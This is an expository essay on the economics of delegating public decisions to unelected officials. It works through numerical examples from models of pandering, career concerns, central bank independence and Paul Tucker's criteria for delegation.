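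In a close race, the president's choice of policy can decide the election. Voters keep a president who chose the popular policy unless results prove her wrong, and drop one who chose the unpopular policy unless results prove her right. She now has a 70 per cent chance of re-election with the popular policy and 30 per cent with the unpopular one, and voters would have to learn the result more than 82 per cent of the time before honesty gave her the better chance. Shotts told Chipman (2016), in *Political Machinations*, that tight races make him "really worried for policymaking". He added that a newly elected leader has an electoral reason not to pander, because the public has time to see the policy work, but that this reason fades as the vote approaches. Newswise's *presidential responsiveness in election year politics* reports that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average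 are the most likely to take unpopular positions, which fits the model.

One illustration is Earl Warren, who in 1950, as governor of California, denounced a plan to make the University of California's faculty sign loyalty oaths. Seven months later, according to Snyder (2011), he proposed an oath for every state employee while facing a difficult re-election campaign against an opponent who had made communist infiltration an issue. His later writings show that he knew the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

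In the model, the president can also make the opposite mistake and choose an unpopular policy that is probably wrong. Suppose her advice favours the popular policy, which is then about 78 per cent likely to be right. She is far behind and can win only if voters see her policy succeed. Voters have an 80 per cent chance of seeing the results of the unpopular policy, but only a 20 per cent chance of seeing those of the popular one. The popular policy then wins her the election about 16 per cent of the time, and the unpopular one about 18 per cent, so if she wants only to win, she chooses the unpopular policy. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts call this "fake leadership". An official who defies public opinion is therefore not necessarily acting on better information, and voters who admire courage in general will sometimes reward a gamble.

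Morrier (2025), in *Challenger entry and electoral accountability*, describes another way this can happen. In his model, less able politicians know only what voters know, so if they followed their own judgment they would always choose the popular policy. An unpopular choice therefore suggests inside knowledge, and a less able incumbent may make one to appear informed. The challenger decides whether to run, and the incumbent has more reason to fake ability if doing so can deter the challenger. If the challenger would stay out anyway, the incumbent has no one to impress, and policy may improve. Making it more expensive to run for office can therefore leave voters better off in some circumstances.

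Candidates who compete by offering policies may also move away from public opinion. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) models two candidates who care only about winning and who each have some private information. In one equilibrium, they exaggerate this information instead of pandering, and voters do better than under full pandering. Voters would do better still if candidates pandered moderately by playing down their information a little, because the winner tends to have the more extreme signal, which is extreme partly because of error. But candidates have no reason to do this, because it loses elections.

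### Voters choose what to look into

All these models take as given the chance that voters learn the results. In practice, people have to make an effort to find out, and they do so for some decisions and not others. *Voter attention and electoral accountability* (Devdariani and Hirsch, 2023) adds that choice to the Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts model by letting the voter make an effort to learn whether the incumbent's policy succeeded. When this takes moderate effort, the voter generally pays more attention after an unpopular policy than after a popular one.

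Learning the results before the vote can reduce pandering, since a politician who makes an unpopular but correct choice can expect somebody to check. A small extension of Maskin and Tirole's arithmetic gives an idea of how much. If voters learn the result of a popular choice with probability qa and of an unpopular one with probability qb, a congruent minister panders when delta(1 − qa − qb) ≥ 1, so only the sum of the two probabilities matters. When delta is 2, the sum must exceed one half to deter her. Voters reach that threshold by checking half of all unpopular decisions and no popular ones, or by checking a quarter of each.

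But attention can also do harm. An incumbent who is ahead may play safe by choosing a policy voters won't examine, and one who is behind may gamble on a policy they will. Devdariani and Hirsch found that when voters choose what to study, their attention can cause pandering or make it worse, but never causes fake leadership. Fake leadership arises only if voters learn more about unpopular policies for some reason other than their own choice of what to study. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2025), in *The Political Economy of Attention*, distinguish attention that people direct towards a goal from attention that events draw. Fake leadership seems most likely with a policy that is bound to make the news whether it works or fails.

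Politicians can also influence the chance of exposure by choosing when to act. Gibbs and Shaver's *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation* (2026) models a politician who may launch a policy early in the term, late, or not at all. Able politicians sometimes design a good policy, and they launch it as soon as they have it. The others never design a good policy, but they can launch a bad one and ask for patience, trying to look like able politicians who have been unlucky.

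Suppose half of politicians are able, an able one has a 50 per cent chance of coming up with a good policy in each half of the term, and a good policy has a 50 per cent chance of showing results in each half. If politicians care only about their reputations, the less able ones will launch a bad policy early a quarter of the time, launch one late a quarter of the time, and otherwise do nothing. Two thirds of early policies are then good, compared with half of late ones. If the chance of a good policy showing results in each half rises to 80 per cent, the less able launch a policy only about 22 per cent of the time, mostly late. Nearly nine in ten early policies are then good, compared with about six in ten late ones.

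So q can differ between decisions on the same issue. A decision in a government's last year has less time to show results than the same decision in its first, and Gibbs and Shaver's result is a reason to expect more bad decisions in that last year. In their model, voters also do worse when good policies take longer to show success, because bad policies are then harder to tell from good ones.

### When more information makes things worse

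More scrutiny is always better if it is always accurate, but not necessarily if it is sometimes wrong. Scott Ashworth and Shotts, in *Does informative media commentary reduce politicians' incentives to pander?* (2010), studied commentators who are honest but make mistakes. Commentary usually reduces pandering in their model, but not always.

Honest commentary can give a politician a reason to pander. Suppose a commentator judges policies correctly 80 per cent of the time, and voters combine that verdict with their own prior belief. If the commentator attacks the ban, voters think it 73 per cent likely to be a mistake. If the commentator attacks the refusal to ban, which voters doubted from the start, they think that 86 per cent likely to be a mistake. Now take a minister who knows the ban is wrong, and whose lead is big enough to survive the first level of suspicion but not the second. Without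 commentary, she could refuse the ban and keep her job. With commentary, she would still keep her job if she imposed the ban, but if she refused it, there is a 20 per cent risk that a mistaken attack would end her career.

A commentator who criticises the government only when the evidence is overwhelming would remove that risk. People normally complain about such "yes-man" media, but in some cases it leads to better policy. Although the mechanism is sound and applies to any reviewer who is sometimes wrong, I would not put much weight on it as advice, since outsiders cannot tell a timid press from a captured one.

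Making deliberation public can also backfire. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models politicians who discuss evidence in private and then choose a policy together. Each may misreport evidence to persuade colleagues to choose the popular option. This incentive weakens as the group grows, because each member shares responsibility with more people and gains less from the policy's popularity. That protection would presumably disappear if voters could see who had argued for what.

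### Results the government did not cause

Feedback is useful only if it reflects the official's decision. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, gives the example of Georgia, whose currency, the lari, began to fall sharply against the dollar at the end of 2014. Many Georgians who earned lari and owed dollars turned against the ruling party, even though the dollar was rising against every currency and an independent central bank was responsible for the exchange rate.

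In Devdariani's model, voters see how well off they are but cannot separate the effect of a policy from the effect of an outside shock, which the politician can foresee. If the shock is very large, the policy makes no difference to the election, so she has no reason to pander. If it is very small, her best chance of winning is to make voters better off with a good policy. Medium-sized shocks give her a reason to pander. If the shock is bad, the popular policy is her only chance of winning, and if it is good, the popular policy protects her in case her own judgement is wrong. Overall, voters are worse off because the politician can foresee the shock.

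*A Model of Electoral Accountability and Union Secession under Supranational Policy Constraints* (Konstantinidis 2025, preliminary draft) adapts Maskin and Tirole's model to a country that has given up some control over policy by joining a union such as the EU. The union imposes austerity, and voters don't know whether the rule binds their government or is an excuse. Voters judge the government by results if they think it is free to choose its policy, and by what it tried to do if they think the rule binds it, since the attempt shows whose interests it serves. Konstantinidis has in mind Greece in September 2015, when voters re-elected the SYRIZA government after it had failed, at great cost, to renegotiate the country's bailout.

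This kind of voting rewards effort more than results, and it makes knowledge less valuable. In the model, a congruent newcomer studies the economy only if (1 − k)(1 − p) is at least the cost of studying it, where k is the probability she assigns to the rule binding, which would leave her no real say. If p is 0.6 and the cost is 0.2, she studies it only if k is at most 0.5.

### Evaluators who inform and do not decide

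If elected officials pander because feedback is slow, a society could try to speed up the feedback instead of taking the decision away from them. Maskin and Tirole discuss independent evaluation boards, such as the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which advise, monitor and write detailed opinions on what elected officials have done, but have no share in the decision. In the model, these boards raise q, the probability that voters learn the results before they vote.

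A modest improvement in voters' chance of learning the truth before the election may be enough to prevent full pandering. Let delta be 2 again, and suppose that events alone give voters a 20 per cent chance (q = 0.2), which makes full pandering possible. An accurate evaluator who reported in time 10 per cent of the time, independently of events, would raise q to 0.28 and rule it out. If the evaluator reported in time in 37.5 per cent of cases, q would rise to 0.5, where forward-looking pandering begins. Voters would then score up to 1.8, against 1.6 from handing the decision to an unaccountable official, and they would keep the power to choose who decides.

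Moving away from full pandering could also improve who runs for office. It makes the job more attractive to congruent candidates, who can now act on their convictions, and less attractive to the rest. Over time this should raise s.

Evaluation is only worth having if somebody can act on it, so the officials under review should be accountable. It is harder to say whether the evaluators should be accountable too. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that an evaluator who had to win elections might pander just as the minister does. Since most voters believe the ban is right, an elected evaluator who reported otherwise would run the same risk as a minister who refused it. She might therefore endorse the ban and leave voters no better informed. Evaluating boards are most often unelected, though Congress has investigating committees made up of elected members.

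It also helps if all voters hear the same evaluator. Li and Hu (2020), in *Electoral Accountability and Selection with Personalized Information Aggregation*, model voters with limited attention who pick up signals about the incumbent that suit them. Committed partisans end up with signals biased towards their own party and have trouble telling good performance from bad. In their model, making voters' signals more alike always improves accountability, while polarisation and shorter attention spans could improve or weaken it.

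An unelected evaluator doesn't have to worry about losing votes, but she may have goals of her own. In another part of the thesis, Devdariani models a biased adviser who has private information and can produce public evidence with effort, with American federal advisory committees in mind. The government does better if it sets formal requirements for that evidence than if it lets the adviser choose how much effort to make. The best rule gets the adviser to report honestly by demanding the most evidence when she reports a high value and relatively little when she reports a low one.

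But an evaluator can't report effects that nobody can know yet. If the pesticide's replacement takes twenty years to poison a river, even a diligent board might raise q only slightly above zero, and the previous section's conclusions about choosing between the politician and the appointee would still apply.

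## Why technical tasks suit officials who want to look competent

In Maskin and Tirole's model, an unaccountable official follows her own convictions whether or not anyone ever learns how her decisions turned out. In Alesina and Tabellini's single-task model, the bureaucrat wants to look able and the politician wants to be re-elected, so both need people to see their results. Neither has to choose between a popular policy and the right one, and they differ only in how hard they try.

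### Ability, effort and luck

Take the job of managing the national debt, which Alesina and Tabellini give as an example of a technical task that officials often hold. How cheaply the state borrows depends on the debt manager's skill, on how hard she works, and on things she can't influence, such as world interest rates. The model adds the three together:

outcome = ability + effort + noise

Ability and luck each follow a bell curve. When the office-holder decides how hard to work, nobody, including her, knows her ability. Afterwards everyone sees the outcome, but nobody can tell how much of it came from ability, effort or luck. Effort can mean working long hours or refusing to use the office for private gain. Both benefit the public in the same way, and the mathematics is the same.

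This version assumes everyone wants the same outcome, so it leaves out tasks that mainly divide gains between groups. It also assumes officials and politicians have the same average ability. Voters should therefore give the task to whichever would work harder. Suppose an effort of a puts a burden of a²/2 on the office-holder, so each further unit adds about a to her burden. The best effort for society is then 1, where one more unit would add as much to her burden as to the outcome.

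### Working to seem able

Economists call the wish to impress future employers "career concerns". The standard model comes from Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which he wrote in 1982 to examine Eugene Fama's claim that the job market keeps managers honest without any need for bonuses. Holmstrom's manager can use effort as a substitute for ability, because employers judge talent by output and harder work raises output. Employers know this and allow for it, so she fools nobody. But she can't stop, because they would then take her lower output as a sign of lower talent. Holmstrom compared her position to a rat race. (Heinsalu (2018), in a *Corrigendum*, fixed some errors in the mathematics and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.)

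Alesina and Tabellini's official is in the same race. Suppose that average ability is 10, that ability and noise both have a variance of 1, and that everyone expects her to make an effort of 0.5. They therefore expect an outcome of 10.5. If the outcome is 12.5, they have a surprise of 2 points to explain. Since ability and luck vary equally, they put half of it down to ability and now rate her at 11. In general, the share of any surprise that they credit to ability is

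variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of noise)

One more unit of effort raises the outcome by 1 and her perceived ability by this share. She maximizes her expected perceived ability minus the cost of her effort, so she works until another unit would cost her more than this share. With the cost assumed here, her effort equals the share, 0.5, which is what everybody expected. If she cut her effort to 0.2, her cost of effort would fall by 0.105, but her expected perceived ability would fall by 0.15.

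### Working to clear a threshold

Voters re-elect the politician if the outcome is at least as good as they would expect from a replacement, who would have average ability and make the usual effort. He therefore wins if his ability and luck together turn out above average, which happens half the time. A little more effort changes the result only if he would otherwise have fallen just short. The chance of such a near miss depends on the height of the bell curve at its centre, where the threshold lies:

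1 / √(2π × (variance of ability + variance of noise))

If winning is worth 1 to him, his effort equals this height. In the example the total variance is 2, so his effort is about 0.28. He gets the same job however far he exceeds the threshold, whereas the official gains from every extra point.

With the variance of noise fixed at 1, the two compare as follows.

| Standard deviation of ability | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
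|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The more widely ability might vary, the more the outcome reveals about it, and the more the official gains by improving the outcome. A politician tries less when ability might vary widely, because the election then depends mostly on how talented he turns out to be, which he can't change.

The official overtakes the politician when the standard deviation of ability reaches about 0.7. That figure assumes, for convenience, that holding office and being thought one unit more able are both worth 1. If office were worth twice as much, the crossing point would rise to about 1.1, and if three times as much, to about 1.45. Alesina and Tabellini say that none of their further results depends on these values, which is true of the direction of the effects. But someone deciding who should manage the debt needs to know which side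 of the crossing point the task is on, and the theory can't determine that. The stakes are probably much larger for a prime minister than for the head of a debt office, which would favour the politician for more tasks than the table suggests.

### What "technical" means here

Alesina and Tabellini conclude that officials suit technical tasks, meaning tasks where ability is very uncertain or matters more than effort. Officials do better at these tasks because they have "stronger incentives to pretend that they are gifted". Higher average ability would be a separate advantage. In the first row of the table, officials' average ability would have to be about 0.16 points higher to make up for their working less.

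Some difficult tasks are not technical in this sense. If no one can forecast currency crises better than anyone else, ability does not vary, and forecasting them belongs with the simple jobs that anybody can do. Alesina and Tabellini expect ability to vary more in difficult tasks, because these often need several skills. If a job needs four unrelated skills, each with a variance of 0.25, the total variance is 1 and the official's effort is 0.5. If the job needed only one of those skills, effort would be 0.2.

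A task can also become less technical over time, as people learn how able the official is. In Holmstrom's model, if ability never changes and both variances start at 1, employers give the first year's result a weight of one half, the second year's one third and the tenth year's only one eleventh. The manager's effort eventually falls to zero unless her ability keeps changing, which gives employers something new to learn. A central banker in her third term may therefore have little reason to work to prove her ability. Careful recruitment can also reduce effort. If better screening cut the standard deviation of ability from 2 to 0.5, the official's effort would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and the public would gain only if the screening also raised average ability by more than 0.6.

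The claim about tasks where ability matters more than effort rests on a footnote, which credits the point to a referee. According to the footnote, multiplying ability by a larger factor K in the formula for the outcome raises the official's effort and lowers the politician's. The politician's effort always falls, but the effect on the official's depends on what observers reward. If they reward what her ability adds to the outcome, raising K from 1 to 2 raises her effort from 0.5 to 0.8. If they reward ability itself, her effort falls to 0.4, because a small difference in ability now makes a large difference to the outcome, so a given amount of extra effort makes her look only slightly more able. The politician's effort falls further, to 0.18, so the official's relative advantage still grows and the conclusion holds.

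Maskin and Tirole use "technical" differently, for questions on which voters have little idea which action is right. A task can be technical in one sense but not the other. For example, voters know they want cheap government borrowing but may have no idea who can deliver it. On another question, they may have no idea what the right answer is, while every candidate for the job would handle it about equally well.

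### Why the two models disagree about poor monitoring

More noise makes both office-holders work less. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that poor monitoring is no reason to prefer either, but their formulas imply that enough noise tips the choice towards the politician, and that more noise alone never tips it towards the official. If noise quadruples the total variance, the official's effort falls to a quarter of what it was and the politician's only to a half. With the variance of ability at 1, raising the variance of noise from 1 to 7 cuts the official's effort from 0.5 to 0.125 and the politician's from 0.28 to 0.14. The politician then works slightly harder than the official, and still does at any higher level of noise.

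These results depend on the assumption of bell curves. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) uses more general assumptions and finds that better information can either strengthen or weaken incentives.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, slow feedback strengthens the case for an unaccountable official. The models disagree partly because their officials have different motives. Poor monitoring does no harm when an official acts on conviction, but Alesina and Tabellini's official works only to be noticed, so she has almost no reason to try if the outcome is almost all luck. The politicians also differ. Maskin and Tirole's politician may pander when voters have no results to judge him by, while Alesina and Tabellini's doesn't choose policy, so the worst he can do is slack off.

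Poor monitoring also means that results may arrive too late for the election in Maskin and Tirole's model, whereas in Alesina and Tabellini's they arrive on time but partly reflect luck. Suppose that the results of a debt strategy are as clear as in the table's middle row but arrive ten years late. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a career-minded official who will still care about her reputation when they arrive would make an effort of about 0.31, down from 0.5. A politician who faces an election in four years would make no effort. Delay therefore favours the appointee in both models, as long as her career or her concern for her reputation lasts long enough. If the results will never be clear, only an appointee with convictions of her own can be expected to do the job well.

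### Who does the judging

Alesina and Tabellini point out that an official's professional peers can evaluate specialised work better than voters can, so its outcomes look less noisy to them. Suppose debt specialists can allow for world interest rates and so face a noise variance of 1, while voters can't and face a variance of 9. If ability has a variance of 1, an official seeking the specialists' approval makes an effort of 0.5, and a politician seeking the voters' approval makes an effort of about 0.13. An official who had to impress the general public would make an effort of only 0.1, less than the politician's, so in this example her whole advantage comes from being judged by experts. A government that appointed officials but gave no specialists the means to assess them would gain little from the change.

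Expert audiences can also create bad incentives. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) cites earlier findings that professionals who care about their reputations distort their advice even when the truth later comes out, that committees present a united front, and that transparency can encourage members to conform. Where a profession has a settled view, an official may find it safer to agree with that view even when it is wrong.

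Alesina and Tabellini acknowledge that foreign policy is an awkward case for their model. It is complex, and how well a given person will conduct it is hard to know in advance, so their result implies that officials should run it, but politicians usually do. Alesina and Tabellini note that foreign policy takes general rather than specialised ability. This weakens the argument about expert peers, since no group of specialists is likely to be much better than voters at judging it, but the argument from uncertain ability still stands. To explain why politicians keep foreign policy, Alesina and Tabellini use a second model, in which the public's goals can change after the official has received her instructions. The single-task model therefore fits debt offices and central banks well, but it gives the wrong answer for an important class of difficult tasks.

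### Looking able at the wrong thing

Career concerns help the public only if the official shows her ability by doing the job well, and she might find some other way to show it. In a 2005 draft of *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini imagined a central banker who ignores inflation and builds her reputation through speeches and books on international relations. They gave several reasons why this is unlikely. Her standing among other central bankers depends on how she handles monetary policy. She can't be sure what future employers will look at, and the task she was given is the obvious guess. Her staff would resist a boss who used the institution for her own ambitions, and the damage to her integrity would hurt her career. People who become central bankers also tend to be better at monetary economics than at diplomacy.

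These replies are convincing about officials who abandon their job, but less so about officials who do the part of it that employers notice. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993) gives the example of a Justice Department lawyer who tries to win as many cases as possible instead of choosing the cases that make economic sense. Future employers know he isn't trying to get the economics right, so they learn nothing about his talent from the economic merit of his cases, and he has no reason to start trying. The point about selection counts against Alesina and Tabellini here, because the department chose him for his legal skill. Tirole also observes that at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, lawyers stress the legal side of the cases they handle and economists stress the economic side.

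In the worst case, the official makes no effort. This can happen when ability multiplies effort instead of adding to it, so that a talented official who makes no effort achieves no more than an untalented one. If everyone expects her to make no effort, they learn nothing about her talent from the outcome, and she gains nothing by trying. With average ability at 1, the same cost of effort and no discounting, there is a second equilibrium in which everyone expects an effort of 1 and she makes it. Her average reputation is the same in both equilibria, so she prefers the one without effort. Alesina and Tabellini say that multiplying ability and effort would give similar results to adding them, but in Tirole's example multiplying them can also lead to no effort at all.

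Tirole suggests that an agency can be helped towards the better equilibrium by a clear goal, such as the US Social Security Administration's goal of paying benefits accurately and on time, or by a forceful leader or a profession whose standards match the task. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, found that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives and that having several missions weakens them, especially when outsiders don't know which mission the agency is pursuing. The case for the career-minded official is therefore strongest for a body with one measurable goal, such as an inflation target, and weaker for an agency that must balance safety against cost, however skilled its staff.

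A career-minded official may also avoid useful risks. In one of Holmstrom's examples, a manager chooses between investments, and employers think she has an even chance of being talented. Suppose a talented manager would succeed with the first project 80 per cent of the time and an untalented one 20 per cent of the time. Success would raise her estimated chance of being talented to 80 per cent, and failure would lower it to 20 per cent. With the second project, a talented manager would succeed 55 per cent of the time and an untalented one 45 per cent, so the result would barely change her reputation. Both projects succeed half the time overall, and the first might be worth far more to the firm. But a manager who dislikes risk will choose the second, or report that she found nothing worth investing in. In another example, the manager can't prove how promising a project looked when she chose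 it, so even a manager who doesn't mind risk invests in nothing.

Later work adds to this concern. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models experts who become more cautious as their reputations grow, because a failure is then more visible and more damaging. The pattern can reverse if failures reveal less. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) discusses other research, which found that a manager who wants to look like a fast learner may rely too much on private information at first and then be reluctant to revise earlier decisions. Alesina and Tabellini's model leaves out these effects because its official chooses only how hard to work.

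*Constraining to Motivate* (2021) suggests ruling out the most extreme option when agents, like Maskin and Tirole's politician, avoid studying a question because acting on the answer could end their careers. An agent can then choose a moderate reform that is better than the uninformed choice and less damaging to her career. Gailmard and Patty's civil servants needed more discretion before they would become experts, but they had secure jobs and cared about policy. Limiting discretion may therefore lead officials to become better informed if they fear for their careers, but less informed if they are committed to policy.

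## Changing public goals, broken promises and the fixed mandate

Alesina and Tabellini use their second model to explain why politicians keep control of foreign policy. In that model, the official pursues a goal set before the public knew what it would want. A fixed mandate can leave the official pursuing the wrong goal, but it can also hold a country to a promise that a politician would break.

### A goal written too early

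Alesina and Tabellini's model has two tasks, and voters will end up caring about only one of them. They will all agree on which one, but they can't know it in advance. For example, a foreign ministry could work on trade with a rival power or on defence against it. Let m be the probability that voters will want trade, which seemed the more likely of the two when they wrote the mandate. (This is q in the paper, but q already stands for feedback here.)

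The mandate gives trade a weight v, which the paper calls delta, and defence a weight 1 − v. Outsiders judge the official's ability by her weighted results. Effort on one task makes effort on the other more burdensome, so she works only on the task with the larger weight. With the cost of effort from the last section, and no noise, her effort equals that weight. If the mandate puts all the weight on trade, her effort on trade is 1. If it puts 0.6 on trade and 0.4 on defence, her effort on trade falls to 0.6 and she still does nothing for defence. Splitting the weight therefore doesn't protect voters if their goals change, so the best mandate names a single goal.

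Alesina and Tabellini argue that an official can't be held to an instruction to do whatever voters turn out to want, because nobody can describe all future circumstances well enough for outsiders to check whether she followed it. The government could poll citizens afterwards, but if her future depended on the polls, she would in effect be a politician.

The politician needs no mandate because voters judge him by how well off they are, so he always works on the task they currently care about. If the standard deviation of ability is 0.5, his effort is about 0.8, and voters get 0.8 for certain. The official gives them 1 if the mandate still fits, which has probability m, and nothing if it doesn't. Voters who don't mind risk should choose the official only if m is above 0.8. More cautious voters, who value an even chance of 1 or nothing the same as a certain 0.28, should choose her only if m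 is above about 0.92.

Unstable preferences and dislike of risk both favour the politician, but they have to outweigh any difference in effort. If the standard deviation of ability were 1, the politician's effort would be only 0.4, and even the cautious voters would prefer the official once m passed about 0.64. Foreign policy belongs with politicians only if the public's goals are very unstable, as Alesina and Tabellini think they are. They cite the change in American preferences after 11 September 2001. By contrast, they expect most people to keep wanting low inflation, with some room for steadying the economy.

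### Who sets the goal and who chooses the means

Society can also divide the work. If a politician who answers to voters sets the mandate once voters' wishes are clear, and a career-minded official then carries it out, voters get an effort of 1 on the right task every time. This is better than either office-holder would achieve alone.

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer distinguish goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank with goal independence chooses its own goals, while one with instrument independence chooses only how to pursue them. Their example of instrument independence was the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose contract with the government stated its goals precisely.

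The division is often less clear. According to van 't Klooster's *Central Banks* (2025), the Bank of England is the only major central bank whose treasury turns its mandate into a working target. US law requires the Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but does not specify what to do when these goals conflict. The Fed chose its own 2 per cent inflation target.

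How often politicians should revise the goal depends on how fast the public changes its mind. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the public permanently changes its mind. A mandate then has an 81 per cent chance of still fitting after four years and a 77 per cent chance after five. In the first example above, where m had to be above 0.8, the mandate would need a review about every four years. The official could stay much longer, since a review changes only her instructions. But politicians who can revise the goal can also do so when they are most tempted to break a promise.

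### Promises worth breaking

Economists call a policy time inconsistent if it is the best one to promise but no longer the best one to carry out once people have relied on the promise. The usual example is low inflation. Suppose society's loss is

inflation² + (output − 1)²

where output is measured from its normal level. Society would like output to be 1 above normal, perhaps because taxes keep the normal level too low. Firms and workers fix prices and wages in advance, so output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than they expected. Each point of surprise inflation adds a point of output.

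If people expect no inflation and the government keeps its promise to deliver none, the loss is 1. If it lets inflation rise to 0.5 instead, output also rises by 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.5, so even a government that wants exactly what the public wants will break the promise. But people can anticipate this. If they expect inflation of 0.5, the government's best choice is 0.75, and expectations keep rising until they reach 1, where further inflation would hurt as much as the extra output would help. Output is then back at its normal level, and the loss is 2, twice what it would have been if the government had kept its promise.

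### How far an official's goals should differ from the public's

Rogoff's answer was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. The drawback appears when the economy suffers shocks. When output falls, for example, some extra inflation would soften the fall, and a banker who hates inflation allows too little of it. Let x be the weight the official puts on output, when society's own weight is 1, and let shocks to output have a variance of 1. Society's expected loss is then

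1 + x² + (1 + x²)/(1 + x)²

The table compares three officials with a government that could commit to zero average inflation and still respond to shocks as society would like.

| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Share of each shock that reaches output | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official with society's weights (x = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| Official with a quarter of the weight on output (x = 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.74 |
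| Official who ignores output (x = 0) | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Government that can bind itself | 0 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

Here the best official has an x of about 0.31, which gives a loss of 1.73. This agrees with Rogoff's general result that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. An official who ignores output still does better than one who shares society's weights, but this advantage shrinks as shocks get larger and reverses when their variance is above 2.

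In 1994 Debelle and Fischer argued that a central bank can be too independent, citing Germany. In the early 1980s the United States lost about 1.8 per cent of GDP for each point by which it reduced inflation. Germany, whose Bundesbank was more independent and had a stronger reputation for fighting inflation, lost about 3.6 per cent. Comparing a few recessions proves little, but in a wider group of industrialised countries output losses were also larger where central banks were more independent. Over longer periods, countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no less growth, though people who dislike inflation may choose both low inflation and an independent bank.

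Setting an official's target can work better than choosing her for her temperament. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that if shocks don't last, society can appoint an official who shares its weights and set her inflation target below the rate it wants. In the example, society wants zero inflation, and a target of −1 would deliver it on average, with the ideal loss of 1.5. But the official would always miss her target, and voters might find it hard to see why this was a success.

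Alesina and Tabellini found another advantage of written goals. In a 2004 version of their paper, voters care equally about jobs and inflation, and unexpected effort against inflation reduces employment. Once expectations are fixed, that effort harms jobs as much as it helps prices, so a politician judged on both makes no effort against inflation. With the standard deviation of ability at 0.5, he makes an effort of 0.4 on jobs. Two officials with one task each would each make an effort of 1, because the one fighting inflation can ignore the effect on jobs. Separating the tasks solves the problem without requiring either official to dislike inflation more than the public does.

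### When delegation is itself a promise

Delegation does not work if the government can take the decision back after people have relied on the official. Suppose the official has an x of 0.25, and people think there is a 20 per cent chance that a government with society's weights will overrule her. Expected inflation rises from 0.25 to about 0.35. Even in years when the government leaves her alone, inflation is then about 0.27 and output about 0.08 below normal, because people had expected more inflation than they got. So threats to overrule her do harm even if nobody carries them out. In May, Schnabel (2026) made a similar point in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, saying that political attacks on central banks could do lasting damage by creating doubt about whether they act free of politics. She was responding to Jerome Powell, who had warned of "legal attacks" on the Federal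 Reserve at his last press conference as its chair.

Banning all intervention would be too strict because the official responds too little to shocks, which matters most when the shocks are very large. Debelle and Fischer describe a model by Susanne Lohmann in which the government can overrule the central banker but suffers a penalty for doing so. The banker then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones. The penalty must be large enough to prevent overrides in ordinary years, so an override that the government must defend in public is better than private pressure.

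### Costs now and benefits later

Politicians may also neglect the future without breaking any promise, when a policy's drawbacks come before an election and its benefits after it. Alesina and Tabellini list this short-termism, along with time inconsistency, among the reasons to prefer officials. Officials often serve longer than the time between elections, and even those with short terms may still be blamed for a short-sighted policy in their next job. A politician's next election may be decided by other issues, and voters may have forgotten his mistakes.

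Long terms also limit how many officials one government can choose. If nine members serve nine-year terms and one leaves each year, a government in power for four years fills four seats, less than a majority. But if the public's goals change, long terms keep the old goals in place, unless the members work to a mandate that politicians can revise.

An official can correct politicians' short-termism without making the decision. Alesina and Tabellini suggest using officials as watchdogs who tell voters what the government is doing, for instance when it hides a deficit in the social security accounts. They cite the European Commission, which had warned voters about governments that broke the EU's limits on deficits. The governments had escaped fines, but Alesina and Tabellini thought the warnings still influenced national policy. In the model, voters use the warning to judge how competent the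 incumbent is, and this makes him think further ahead even though they aren't trying to punish short-sightedness.

### Tucker's tests for delegation

The models identify factors to consider, but a legislature needs rules it can apply. Paul Tucker, who held senior posts at the Bank of England until 2013, proposed some in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He defines an independent agency as one insulated from day-to-day politics because its policymakers have secure jobs, control their own policy tools and don't depend on an annual budget vote. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven criteria that a task must meet before a legislature delegates it to such an agency. Most of them resemble a result from the models.

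| Tucker's criterion | Closest result in the models |
|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Alesina and Tabellini's official works only on the goal in her mandate |
| Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost | Alesina and Tabellini's two-task model |
| Government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy | Rogoff's central banker |
| The tools should work, and experts outside the agency understand the subject | Alesina and Tabellini's expert peers, who judge officials better than voters can |
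| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Alesina and Tabellini on compensating losers |
| The legislature can oversee the agency | None (Maskin and Tirole leave supervisors out) |
| Society can offer officials enough esteem to keep them to the goal | Career concerns |

Tucker argues in an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, that technical difficulty is not a reason to delegate decisions, because experts can publish advice and let politicians decide. Maskin and Tirole's model supports him only in part. Advice, like an evaluator's report, can stop a politician who strongly wants to stay in office from pandering, but only if voters hear and believe it before the election.

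Tucker's main reason for delegating is the need for credible commitment. But he says every part of government has commitment problems, so this reason alone would justify delegating nearly everything, including the tax policy that Alan Blinder wanted to give to an independent agency. Tucker's other criteria rule out tax and social security because they mainly determine who gets what, and much environmental policy because he thinks the public hasn't agreed on its purpose.

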